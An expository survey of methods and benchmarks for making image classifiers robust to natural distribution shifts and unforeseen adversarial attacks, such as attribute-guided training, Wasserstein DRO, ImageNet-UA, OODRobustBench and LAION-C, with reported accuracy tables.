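A snow generator has to be trained on pictures of snow. Sometimes a developer has no examples of the new condition but can still name what will change, such as the camera's tilt, the blur of the lens, or the size and position of objects. *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this situation that needs only the ordinary training data and a list of the attributes that may vary.

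Write α for the attributes of a picture, such as its angle of rotation or the size of the object in it. Gokhale and colleagues start from this objective:

minimise over θ: sum over i of [ maximum over α̂ with |α̂ − αᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x_α̂, yᵢ) ]

Here x_α̂ is the picture as it would look with the attributes α̂. Nobody can compute that picture exactly from a photograph, so a differentiable stand-in F(x, α), which they call a surrogate function, alters the picture instead. They use three of these:

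- For objects, AttGAN, a network originally designed to edit faces, changes size, shape, material or position according to 13 yes-or-no attributes.
- For geometry, a spatial transformer rotates, shifts and scales the picture according to six numbers.
- For corruptions, a blur filter and Gaussian noise each have an adjustable strength.

### A search for distant pictures

Training begins with several epochs on clean pictures. The method then adds altered pictures at regular intervals:

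1. Take a sample of training pictures and give each one starting attributes α′.
2. Adjust α′ with 10 or 15 gradient steps that lower the quantity: classification loss − β · (λ₁‖z − z′‖² + λ₂‖α − α′‖²). Here z and z′ are the classifier's internal features for the original and altered pictures.
3. Add the altered pictures to the training data with their original labels, and continue training.

This search lowers the classification loss, whereas the maximum in the objective raises it. The search therefore favours pictures that differ greatly from the original but that the classifier still labels correctly. The classification term protects the label, since a surrogate could otherwise turn a red cube blue. With a large β, AttGAN did produce pictures containing several objects in different colours. However, the term also steers the search away from the pictures with the highest classification loss,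 which ordinary adversarial training would choose.

### Objects in new places and shifted digits

To test changes to objects, Gokhale and colleagues built CLEVR-Singles, a set of computer-generated pictures of single objects. The classifier has to identify which of eight colours the object is, while shape, size, material and position vary. In one split, small objects appear only in the northwest of the training scenes, medium ones in the northeast and large ones in the southeast. The test pictures show other combinations, such as small objects in the southeast. In the other split, called "material and position", metal and rubber objects both appear in the north during training and in the south during testing, so only the position is new.

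For geometry, they trained on ordinary MNIST digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, shifted by up to 10 pixels, or scaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Two of the baselines, GUD and M-ADA, add adversarial pixel changes to imitate unfamiliar data. A third trains on altered digits from a generator that Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, had fitted to examples of these transformations. Accuracies are in per cent:

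| Training | Size and position | Material and position | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.9 | 59.9 | 84.4 | 27.7 | 95.8 | 21.9 |
| GUD | 93.7 | 65.0 | 86.1 | 29.1 | 97.9 | 23.1 |
| M-ADA | 94.5 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 29.3 | 98.3 | 22.7 |
| Learned set | – | – | 87.9 | 45.4 | 96.0 | 39.4 |
| Attribute-guided | 95.2 | 69.5 | 84.9 | 53.0 | 96.1 | 41.4 |

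On objects in new positions, the attribute-guided classifier beat M-ADA by four points but was still 30 points less accurate than on familiar positions. AttGAN was trained on the same northern scenes as the classifier, so its training data included no southern objects. On digits, almost all the gain came from shifts, and three of the other methods did better on rotation. Increasing the share of altered pictures in the training set from 30% to 70% raised accuracy on the combined changes from 41.4% to 50.3%.

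The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a classifier trained on random rotations and shifts from the named range. In many of the traffic-sign experiments, random draws worked about as well as a search, and they need no surrogate gradients. The closest comparison here is the learned set, which was only two points behind on the combined changes. So it is unclear how much of the gain on digits comes from the search and how much comes simply from training on rotated and shifted digits.

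### Blur and noise as stand-ins for weather

The third test used CIFAR-10-C at its highest severity. The new baselines were adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked pictures, and test-time training, which updates the classifier on each test picture before it answers:

| Training | Clean | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
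| Standard | 90.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| M-ADA | – | 75.6 | 63.8 | 54.2 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Logit pairing | 83.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Test-time training | 92.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| Attributes: blur | 91.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 49.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 |
| Attributes: noise | 90.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Attributes: both | 89.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.3 |

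GUD averaged 58.3%, and two baselines that add a rotation-prediction task during training averaged 67.0% and 68.3%. The weather result is the most interesting because accuracy on snow, frost and fog rose by about seven points, even though neither surrogate produces them. The gains on blur and noise are less surprising because the developer had named both in advance.

### Learning the set from pairs

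Wong and Kolter need pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after the change, which is more data than an attribute list, but they need no formula or hand-picked surrogate. They train a conditional variational autoencoder with three parts. An encoder takes both pictures and summarises the change in a short code z. A second network takes only the original and predicts which codes are likely. A decoder g takes the original and the code, and is trained to reproduce the changed picture. Training penalises errors in the reproduction and any mismatch between the encoder's codes and the predicted ones.

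After training, the perturbation set is a ball of codes passed through the decoder:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

with z measured relative to the predicted centre and spread. PGD can search this ball just as it searches a ball of pixel changes. Wong and Kolter prove that a low enough training loss has two consequences: the set contains a close match for the changed pictures in the data, and random draws from it tend to resemble them. The proof does not cover changes missing from the pairs.

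They trained on 12 CIFAR-10 corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out noise, and held back three more for testing. The last column is accuracy under a search within the learned set, at the largest of three radii:

| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
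| Random draws from the set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Search of the set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training with the generator helped even on unseen corruptions, where it beat training on the corrupted pictures by almost five points. The search barely improved on random draws, except in the worst-case column, where the test uses the same generator as training.

Wong and Kolter trained networks to label the material at every pixel, using a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Under varied lighting, training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training on lighting changes from a learned generator and 37.2% for training with one fixed light. Under the worst lighting the generator could produce, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. A developer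 who already has varied photographs and expects ordinary lighting would do better to train on them directly.

### Describing the change in words

Text-to-image models let users specify changes to an image in plain language. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses them to build harder tests rather than for training. A language model edits a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" by adding another object, changing the dragonfly's appearance or changing the setting. A filter removes captions to which a second language model assigns low probability. An image generator draws the rest, and an object detector discards pictures in which it does not detect the dragonfly. The method keeps the picture with the highest loss on a ResNet-50 and edits its caption again, up to three times.

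Image classifiers' accuracy fell by about 45% on these tests. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Their accuracy fell by at most about a point on generated pictures with unedited captions, so the artificial look of the images does not explain the larger drop. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 and two versions trained with augmentation for distribution shift did no better than a standard one.

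Some of the drop probably comes from wrong labels. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures and did not see the named object in 79 that the detector had accepted. A search for the highest loss would tend to select such pictures. Wrong labels would also be a problem if a developer trained on them.

### A ball of distributions

All the methods so far search for a bad version of each picture separately. Distributionally robust optimisation instead searches for a bad *distribution* of data, changing which pictures occur and how often. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance to define the set of distributions to search.

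The training distribution is like a set of equal piles of sand, one at each picture's location. The transport cost of moving sand is the amount moved times c, here the squared distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total transport cost of reshaping one into the other, and a Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training distribution.

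The adversary's budget is shared across all the pictures. With four pictures and ρ = 1, an adversary can move every picture by a distance of 1, or leave three alone and move the fourth by 2, because (0 + 0 + 0 + 2²)/4 = 1. Ordinary adversarial training would cap each move at 1. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that this cap is a special case of the Wasserstein ball, in which distance is measured by the longest move instead of an average.

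Searching over all distributions in a ball is intractable for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a price γ for each unit of cost:

minimise over θ: average over i of φ(θ, zᵢ), where φ(θ, z₀) = maximum over z of [ L(θ, z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

This turns the search over distributions back into a separate search for each training example. Each search starts from the original picture and runs gradient ascent on the loss minus the moving cost, with no projection needed. The paper uses 15 steps per search, and training takes 5 to 10 times as long as standard training.

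A large enough penalty on movement makes the inner problem easy. Suppose moving a distance t in some direction raises the loss by 2t + 1.5t² and incurs a penalty of γt²/2. With γ = 5, the net gain is 2t − t², which has a single peak at t = 1 that gradient ascent will find. With γ = 3, the squared terms cancel and the gain rises without limit. In general, γ must exceed the curvature of the loss. This requires a network with smooth activations, because finding the worst case is NP-hard for networks that use the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.

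### What the certificate covers

The method comes with a bound that holds with high probability for every budget ρ:

worst average loss within ρ of the true distribution ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training data + statistical error

PGD training gives no such bound, because PGD may miss the worst change. But the bound is on average loss, so it guarantees nothing about any single picture. Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical error may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of the certificate they plot. On MNIST, the inner problem had a single peak for 98% of training pictures at their main setting. When they halved the penalty to allow larger changes, this condition failed for more than 10% of pictures, and the method became a heuristic like the others. The method also did worse than PGD training against large attacks.

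They also tested robustness to changes in physics, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. The robust controller was trained against an adversary that nudged the pole's state after each move. Under the original physics, both the standard and the robust controllers kept the pole up for essentially all of the 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the standard controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With a shorter pole the figures were 245 and 400, and with stronger gravity 190 and 399. These changes make the pole fall faster, which is roughly the effect the nudges had during training.

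### Real shifts outside the ball

The light fog described earlier moves an ImageNet picture by a distance of about 76, which is nearly 5,800 when squared. A ball with the familiar radius of 3 allows an average squared distance of 9, enough to put fog in roughly one picture in 640, so a foggy week lies well outside it. The adversary would seldom choose fog even within the ball, because small changes tailored to the classifier raise the loss more for the same distance. Sinha and colleagues also set an infinite cost on changing a label, so their ball contains no distribution in which some classes become more common.

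A bigger ball creates the opposite problem. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, argue that relaxed Wasserstein methods admit many distributions unlike any realistic data, and that guarding against these worsens average performance. They search instead over the distributions that a generative model, such as a diffusion model, can produce:

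minimise over θ: maximum over generators g with J(g) ≤ ε of the average loss on data from g

J(g) is the generator's training loss on the original data. The inner search adjusts the generator to produce harder data, while the limit on J keeps it able to produce the original data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) had proposed the same kind of constraint, and *3D-Learning* (2026) applies it to models that learn to make good decisions from uncertain forecasts. Wen and Yang report better results under shift than earlier generative methods in image classification and time-series prediction.

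Limiting J limits the divergence KL(P₀‖P_g), where P₀ is the original distribution and P_g is the generator's. This ensures that the generator still covers the original data, but not that its new examples are realistic. If 90% of its output follows P₀ and the other 10% is arbitrary nonsense, the divergence is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The realism of new examples depends on how well the generator extrapolates.

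### The trade-off with unlimited data

Mehrabi and colleagues asked whether robustness to a Wasserstein adversary must cost accuracy even with infinite data and computing power. For linear regression they derive an exact formula. If R(θ) is the mean squared error on ordinary data and ε² is the squared budget, the worst error in the ball is

(√R(θ) + ε‖θ‖)²

The second term penalises large coefficients, because they amplify any change in the input. For example, with one input of variance 1, a true slope of 2, noise of variance 1, and ε = 0.5, the true slope gives an ordinary error of 1 and a worst-case error of (1 + 0.5 × 2)² = 4. The slope that minimises the worst-case error is about 1.42, which lowers that error to 3.48 but raises the ordinary error to 1.33.

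The trade-off disappears when two classes form round clusters of equal spread and the adversary's changes are measured by Euclidean distance, because the same linear classifier is then best with and without the adversary. With l-infinity distance, the trade-off generally returns. In simulations of two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, wider networks had lower error both with and without the adversary, but the trade-off remained. The loss in clean accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the distance measure suits the shape of the data.

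### Between the average and the worst case

A developer may want more protection than average performance provides without preparing for the single worst change. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a family of objectives with one parameter, q:

minimise over θ: average over examples of ( average over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average over random changes, as in data augmentation. As q grows, high losses dominate, and in the limit only the maximum counts. Suppose two classifiers face the same four equally likely changes. Classifier A has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and classifier B has a loss of 0.8 each time:

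| Objective | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (average) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| q = 2 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| q = 10 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.80 |

A is better on average, and B is better at q = 2 or above. In training, each change's weight in the update is proportional to L^(q−1), where L is its loss. All four changes therefore count equally at q = 1, while at q = 2 the largest loss in A's row has 71% of the weight.

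Random sampling estimates these objectives badly when q is large, because it rarely finds the few changes with high loss. Rice and colleagues use a Markov chain that moves gradually towards such changes. They measured CIFAR-10 classifiers on l-infinity changes of up to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, with these losses:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
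| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random noise is better up to q = 10, and PGD training is better from q = 100. Natural conditions don't determine q, so the choice depends on how much a developer fears rare failures.

Training on an intermediate objective worked on MNIST. A network trained at q = 1,000 had a lower average loss under random changes (0.024) than networks trained with random noise (0.032) or PGD (0.039). Its loss under a PGD attack was 1.65, compared with 7.36 for random-noise training and 0.27 for PGD training. Each update used 25 samples per example, with two gradient steps for each sample. On CIFAR-10, a good estimate of the objective required too many samples for training to be practical, and Rice and colleagues leave open how to reduce the computation.

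## Large evaluations on conditions the models were not trained for

Most of the experiments so far compared a few models on changes that the method's own developers had chosen. Three larger evaluations tested many more models under conditions absent from their training. A 2020 study of ImageNet classifiers tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to real photographs. ImageNet-UA tests whether training against one attack protects a model against others. OODRobustBench attacks images that come from a different source than the training data or have been corrupted, to test whether adversarial training still protects the model on such images.

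### From artificial changes to real photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of the classifiers, 86 used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 were trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set. Most of the conditions alter existing pictures with corruptions, attacks or a change of artistic style.

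Seven of the conditions are natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but all 78 standard models in the study did worse on the new one.

More accurate models also tend to be more accurate under a shift, so a higher score on ImageNetV2 may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness. Write acc₁ for a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ for its accuracy under the shift. Then

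ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where β(acc₁) is the accuracy one would expect under the shift from a standard model with the same clean accuracy. To find β, they convert each accuracy p into ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and fit a straight line through the converted scores of the standard models.

Suppose the line shows that some shift halves the odds. A standard network with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so one would expect 2 to 1 under the shift, or 66.7%. Adversarial training then lowers the network's clean accuracy to 75%, which is 3 to 1, and the expected accuracy under the shift falls to 60%. If the network actually scores 64%, its effective robustness is +4 points. It is still less accurate than the standard network under the shift, so nobody should prefer it. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness:

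τ = acc₂ with the method − acc₂ without it

In the example, τ = 64 − 66.7 = −2.7 points. A useful method needs both numbers to be positive.

Adversarially trained models showed much the same pattern on real video. On two of the natural shifts, a model is counted as right only if it correctly classifies every frame within ten frames of a chosen one. The average effective robustness of adversarially trained models was +6.7 points on one of these test sets and +4.9 on the other. But relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues averaged over ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so it makes sense that training on slight changes would make the answers more consistent, but this didn't make up for the accuracy the models lost on single frames.

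No robustness method, including adversarial training, gave a consistent gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. For standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95).

ImageNet-R, which includes pictures of paintings and toys, was an exception. A network that combined PGD training with layers that smooth its internal features had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. AdvProp reached 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any model without extra data. The pyramid experiments later produced large gains on ImageNet-R too, but Kireev and colleagues' models, trained at much smaller radii, did not improve on it.

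Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million pictures from a Google collection, had 1.1, meaning that its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of -0.2 points, so a large dataset alone isn't enough.

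Artificial tests predicted these results badly, although they would have been a convenient substitute for new test sets, which take months to collect. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation for robustness to PGD attacks was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but models trained on those corruptions were not noticeably more robust to the natural shifts.

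The choice of corruptions may explain part of this. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites 2021 work by Laugros and colleagues, who found a much stronger correlation when the artificial tests covered a broad range of changes.

### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Attackers can switch to a method the defender has never seen, which is another kind of distribution shift. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA to measure how well defences handle such attacks. The first version has six test attacks, which they ask developers not to train on. For each attack, they add up a model's accuracy at six strengths and express the sum as a percentage of the sum for networks trained against that attack.

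They trained networks on ImageNet-100 at different l-infinity radii, on the 0–255 scale:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against l-infinity | Score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only on l-infinity attacks would choose a radius of 16. That network does worse against the other attacks than one trained at a radius of 4, and its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower. Training on l-2 attacks generalised better, with a score of 50.7 at a clean accuracy of 76.8%. It helped substantially against every unseen attack except fog, the condition on which adversarial training also lowered accuracy in CIFAR-10-C. Training on l-infinity and l-2 attacks together doubled the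 computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has 18 new attacks and covers all of ImageNet. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that draws a pattern on the picture x or distorts it, with the numbers δ controlling the details. PGD then looks for the worst details within a size limit:

maximise over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, A(x, δ), y)

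Robey and colleagues searched their snow generator in the same way, but here a fixed formula replaces the learned generator. The snow attack, for instance, scatters flakes over the picture and adjusts the intensity of each one. In examples from Kang and colleagues, the search made the flakes fainter but more damaging than those in random snow.

Eight attacks count towards the final score, UA2:

- Wood lays rings over the picture, like the grain of a plank.
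- Glitch turns the picture grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- JPEG alters the numbers in the compressed version of the picture.
- Gabor covers parts of the picture with striped noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel replaces blocks of the picture with their average colour, to a varying degree.
- Snow adds flakes.
- Elastic, the only one of the eight from earlier work, warps the picture.

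UA2 is the plain average of a model's accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that the attacked pictures still showed what they were supposed to. In per cent, the results include:

| Model | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
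| ResNet-50, l-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B, l-infinity at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, ranked first without any adversarial training, although it is a much larger network than the adversarially trained ViT-B that ranked second. DINOv2 resists polygon attacks nearly six times as often as the ViT-B, but the ViT-B is far better against altered JPEG data and about twice as good against snow. Neither is close to safe, since even DINOv2 gets almost three quarters of the attacked images wrong.

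Combining adversarial training with data augmentation worked well on CIFAR-10. PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, raised the UA2 of a network adversarially trained at 4/255 from 37.3% to 45.1%, and its clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%. On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training reached a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against bounded pixel changes.

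One of the larger gains is doubtful. Kaufmann and colleagues report that a network trained on several attacks with learned noise scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single pixel-space ball. But the same paper also gives 45.8% for an l-2-trained network of the same design, which would reduce the gain from about thirty points to about five.

### Attacks on pictures from a new source

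Both programmes change one thing at a time, either the pictures or the attack. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also combine changed pictures with an attack. For example, they take a foggy test picture, run the attack that the model trained against, and check whether the answer is still right. This measures robustness under dataset shift. They collected 187 models from public sources and trained another 519.

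The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: the 15 usual corruptions, four natural test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. It also has six threat shifts, in which the images come from the original source but the attack has an unforeseen type or size. For a CIFAR-10 model trained at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, these are a larger l-infinity attack (12/255), an l-2 attack, two perceptual attacks that use LPIPS, a warping attack and a recolouring attack.

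Models' accuracy under attack on pictures from a shifted dataset rose linearly with their accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures. For most dataset shifts, the line explains over 90% of the variation between models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark's main table is 70.7% accurate under attack on ordinary pictures and 44.4% on shifted ones, while the least robust scores 43.3% and 25.3%. A line through these two points has a slope of about 0.7, so ten more points of accuracy on ordinary pictures come with only about seven more on shifted ones.

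If one extends that line to a model with perfect robustness on ordinary pictures, it reaches 65% on shifted ones. Lin Li and colleagues do the same with a line fitted to all the models:

ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

They get 66%. The table gives the average loss of attacked accuracy, in points, and the predicted ceilings, in per cent:

| Models | Loss, dataset shift | Loss, threat shift | Ceiling, dataset shift | Ceiling, threat shift |
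|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

The ceiling is a forecast for methods like the current ones. It extends the line well past the best existing model, and the line predicts some conditions poorly. Under noise, fog and low contrast, the models scatter more widely around it, and the scatter grows when Lin Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models. The slope also varies greatly between conditions. For fog on ImageNet it is about 0.1, so a ten-point gain on ordinary pictures corresponds to a gain of about one point in fog.

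Under threat shift, the relation depends on the kind of attack. Robustness to pixel perturbations in one norm ball predicts robustness to larger balls and balls of other norms fairly well. For l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, however, it barely predicts robustness to warping or to one of the perceptual attacks.

### Training choices that beat the line

A model's adversarial effective robustness is its distance above the line, calculated in the same way as ρ but with accuracy under attack in place of ordinary accuracy. Extra training data helped, whether real or generated. Of the network designs tested, the vision transformer was furthest above the line. Larger networks were above the line under dataset shift but well below it under threat shift, because their robustness to the attack they were trained on grew much faster than their robustness to others. Most advanced augmentation methods raised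 robustness but, under dataset shift, left the model further below the line than simple cropping did.

Three variants of adversarial training were well above the line under threat shift. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and final weights to a fixed length, was 16.2 points above it. Max-margin training, which chooses a separate radius for each picture, was 10.7 points above, and adaptive smoothing, which blends the outputs of a standard and a robust network, was 9.4 points above. All three also improved robustness to the familiar attack. Variation regularisation, which penalises differences in a network's internal features, was above the line under both kinds of shift but made the network less robust on ordinary pictures.

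These gains are worth testing again with other attacks, because a network with rescaled features can look robust when the attack works badly against it. Lin Li and colleagues compared their main attack with AutoAttack, a slower and stronger standard, and found similar results. But that check covered only pixel attacks, and much of the advantage under threat shift could come from the other four attacks.

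### Different verdicts on the same model

OODRobustBench also includes models designed for corruptions instead of attacks, so one can put the questions of all three programmes to the same CIFAR-10 model. CARD-Deck, a group of pruned networks that vote on the answer, led a public ranking for corruptions. The table compares it with ordinary PGD training and with perceptual adversarial training plus variation regularisation. All figures are accuracy in per cent, except for effective robustness, which is in points:

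| Model | Clean | Dataset shift | Effective robustness | Dataset shift, attacked | Threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | +5.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| Perceptual, with regularisation | 72.5 | 56.8 | +1.3 | 17.4 | 47.8 |

CARD-Deck is an excellent choice when judged by effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues used, though the dataset shifts here include corruptions as well as natural test sets. It is useless on ImageNet-UA, where the perceptual model does best. PGD training has the worst effective robustness of the three but performs best when shift and attack are combined.

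A model from Kireev and colleagues' work has the same problem as CARD-Deck. Judging by its clean accuracy, it is their combination of RLAT and AugMix, which did well on CIFAR-10-C. It was 80.3% accurate under dataset shift, but attacks at 8/255, far larger than the changes it trained on, reduced its accuracy to 0.1% even on ordinary pictures. This weakness would matter to someone building a filter for banned images, though a camera maker worried about frost might reasonably ignore it.

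Evaluators should therefore state which of these questions their evaluation answers and what the developer used for tuning. ImageNet-UA keeps eight attacks for the final test and leaves the other 11 out of the score so that developers can use them to choose a radius or a training schedule. Spare conditions are of little use unless they differ from the test conditions, and the four spare corruptions in the CIFAR-10 experiments were too similar to the test corruptions.

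The strength of the attack can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Kang and colleagues tested six sizes of each attack, using 200 search steps compared with 10 for most attacks in training. One l-2-trained network appeared to resist warping, but its accuracy collapsed when they increased the amount of warping. In the first version of ImageNet-UA, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2, more than any other method without adversarial training. In the revised version, AugMix combined with another augmentation scored 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for standard training. Both the attacks and the scoring changed between versions. The first version scored models across six strengths, including mild ones, while the revised version used a single medium strength at which most ResNet-50s fail. Reporting accuracy at several strengths would show whether a method helps only against mild attacks.

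Every robustness figure should be reported with clean accuracy. For l-2 training on ImageNet, increasing the radius from 1 to 5 raised UA2 from 6.4% to 13.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 69.1% to 56.1%, a loss few developers would accept. Some newer work reports both. For example, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) measures accuracy with and without an attack under both corruptions and natural shifts.

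Averages over conditions can hide a failure that would matter in use, for example to someone with a noisy camera. Helper-based adversarial training, which adds extra training examples to limit the loss of clean accuracy, ranked 22nd among l-infinity models on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 57th under distribution shift. Nearly all of that fall came from noise. Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy under attack by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model.

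### Benchmarks for models trained on the web

By 2025, the largest models had probably been trained on images with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found examples like those in ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital groups. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model was trained on many such images.

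They designed six distortions that hardly anyone would post online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in short vertical strokes. The remaining four shift strips of the picture sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches from other photographs, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat, and five strengths. Besides 58 models, 19 people took it in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Accuracies in per cent, with ImageNet accuracy for comparison, were:

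| Model or person | ImageNet | LAION-C | Mosaic | Shifted strips | Checkerboard | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 40.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
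| Best person | – | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

The two EVA models, large vision transformers, beat the best person overall, although people did slightly better on mosaics and shifted strips. Some of the models' advantage may come from the background. At the highest strength, the patches hide more than 90% of the object, and Fanfei Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background is still visible.

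LAION-C also reports how much training on the test distortions helps. After further training on other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, one large transformer's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical strokes, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%. LAION-C will therefore stop measuring robustness to unfamiliar conditions once developers train on it.

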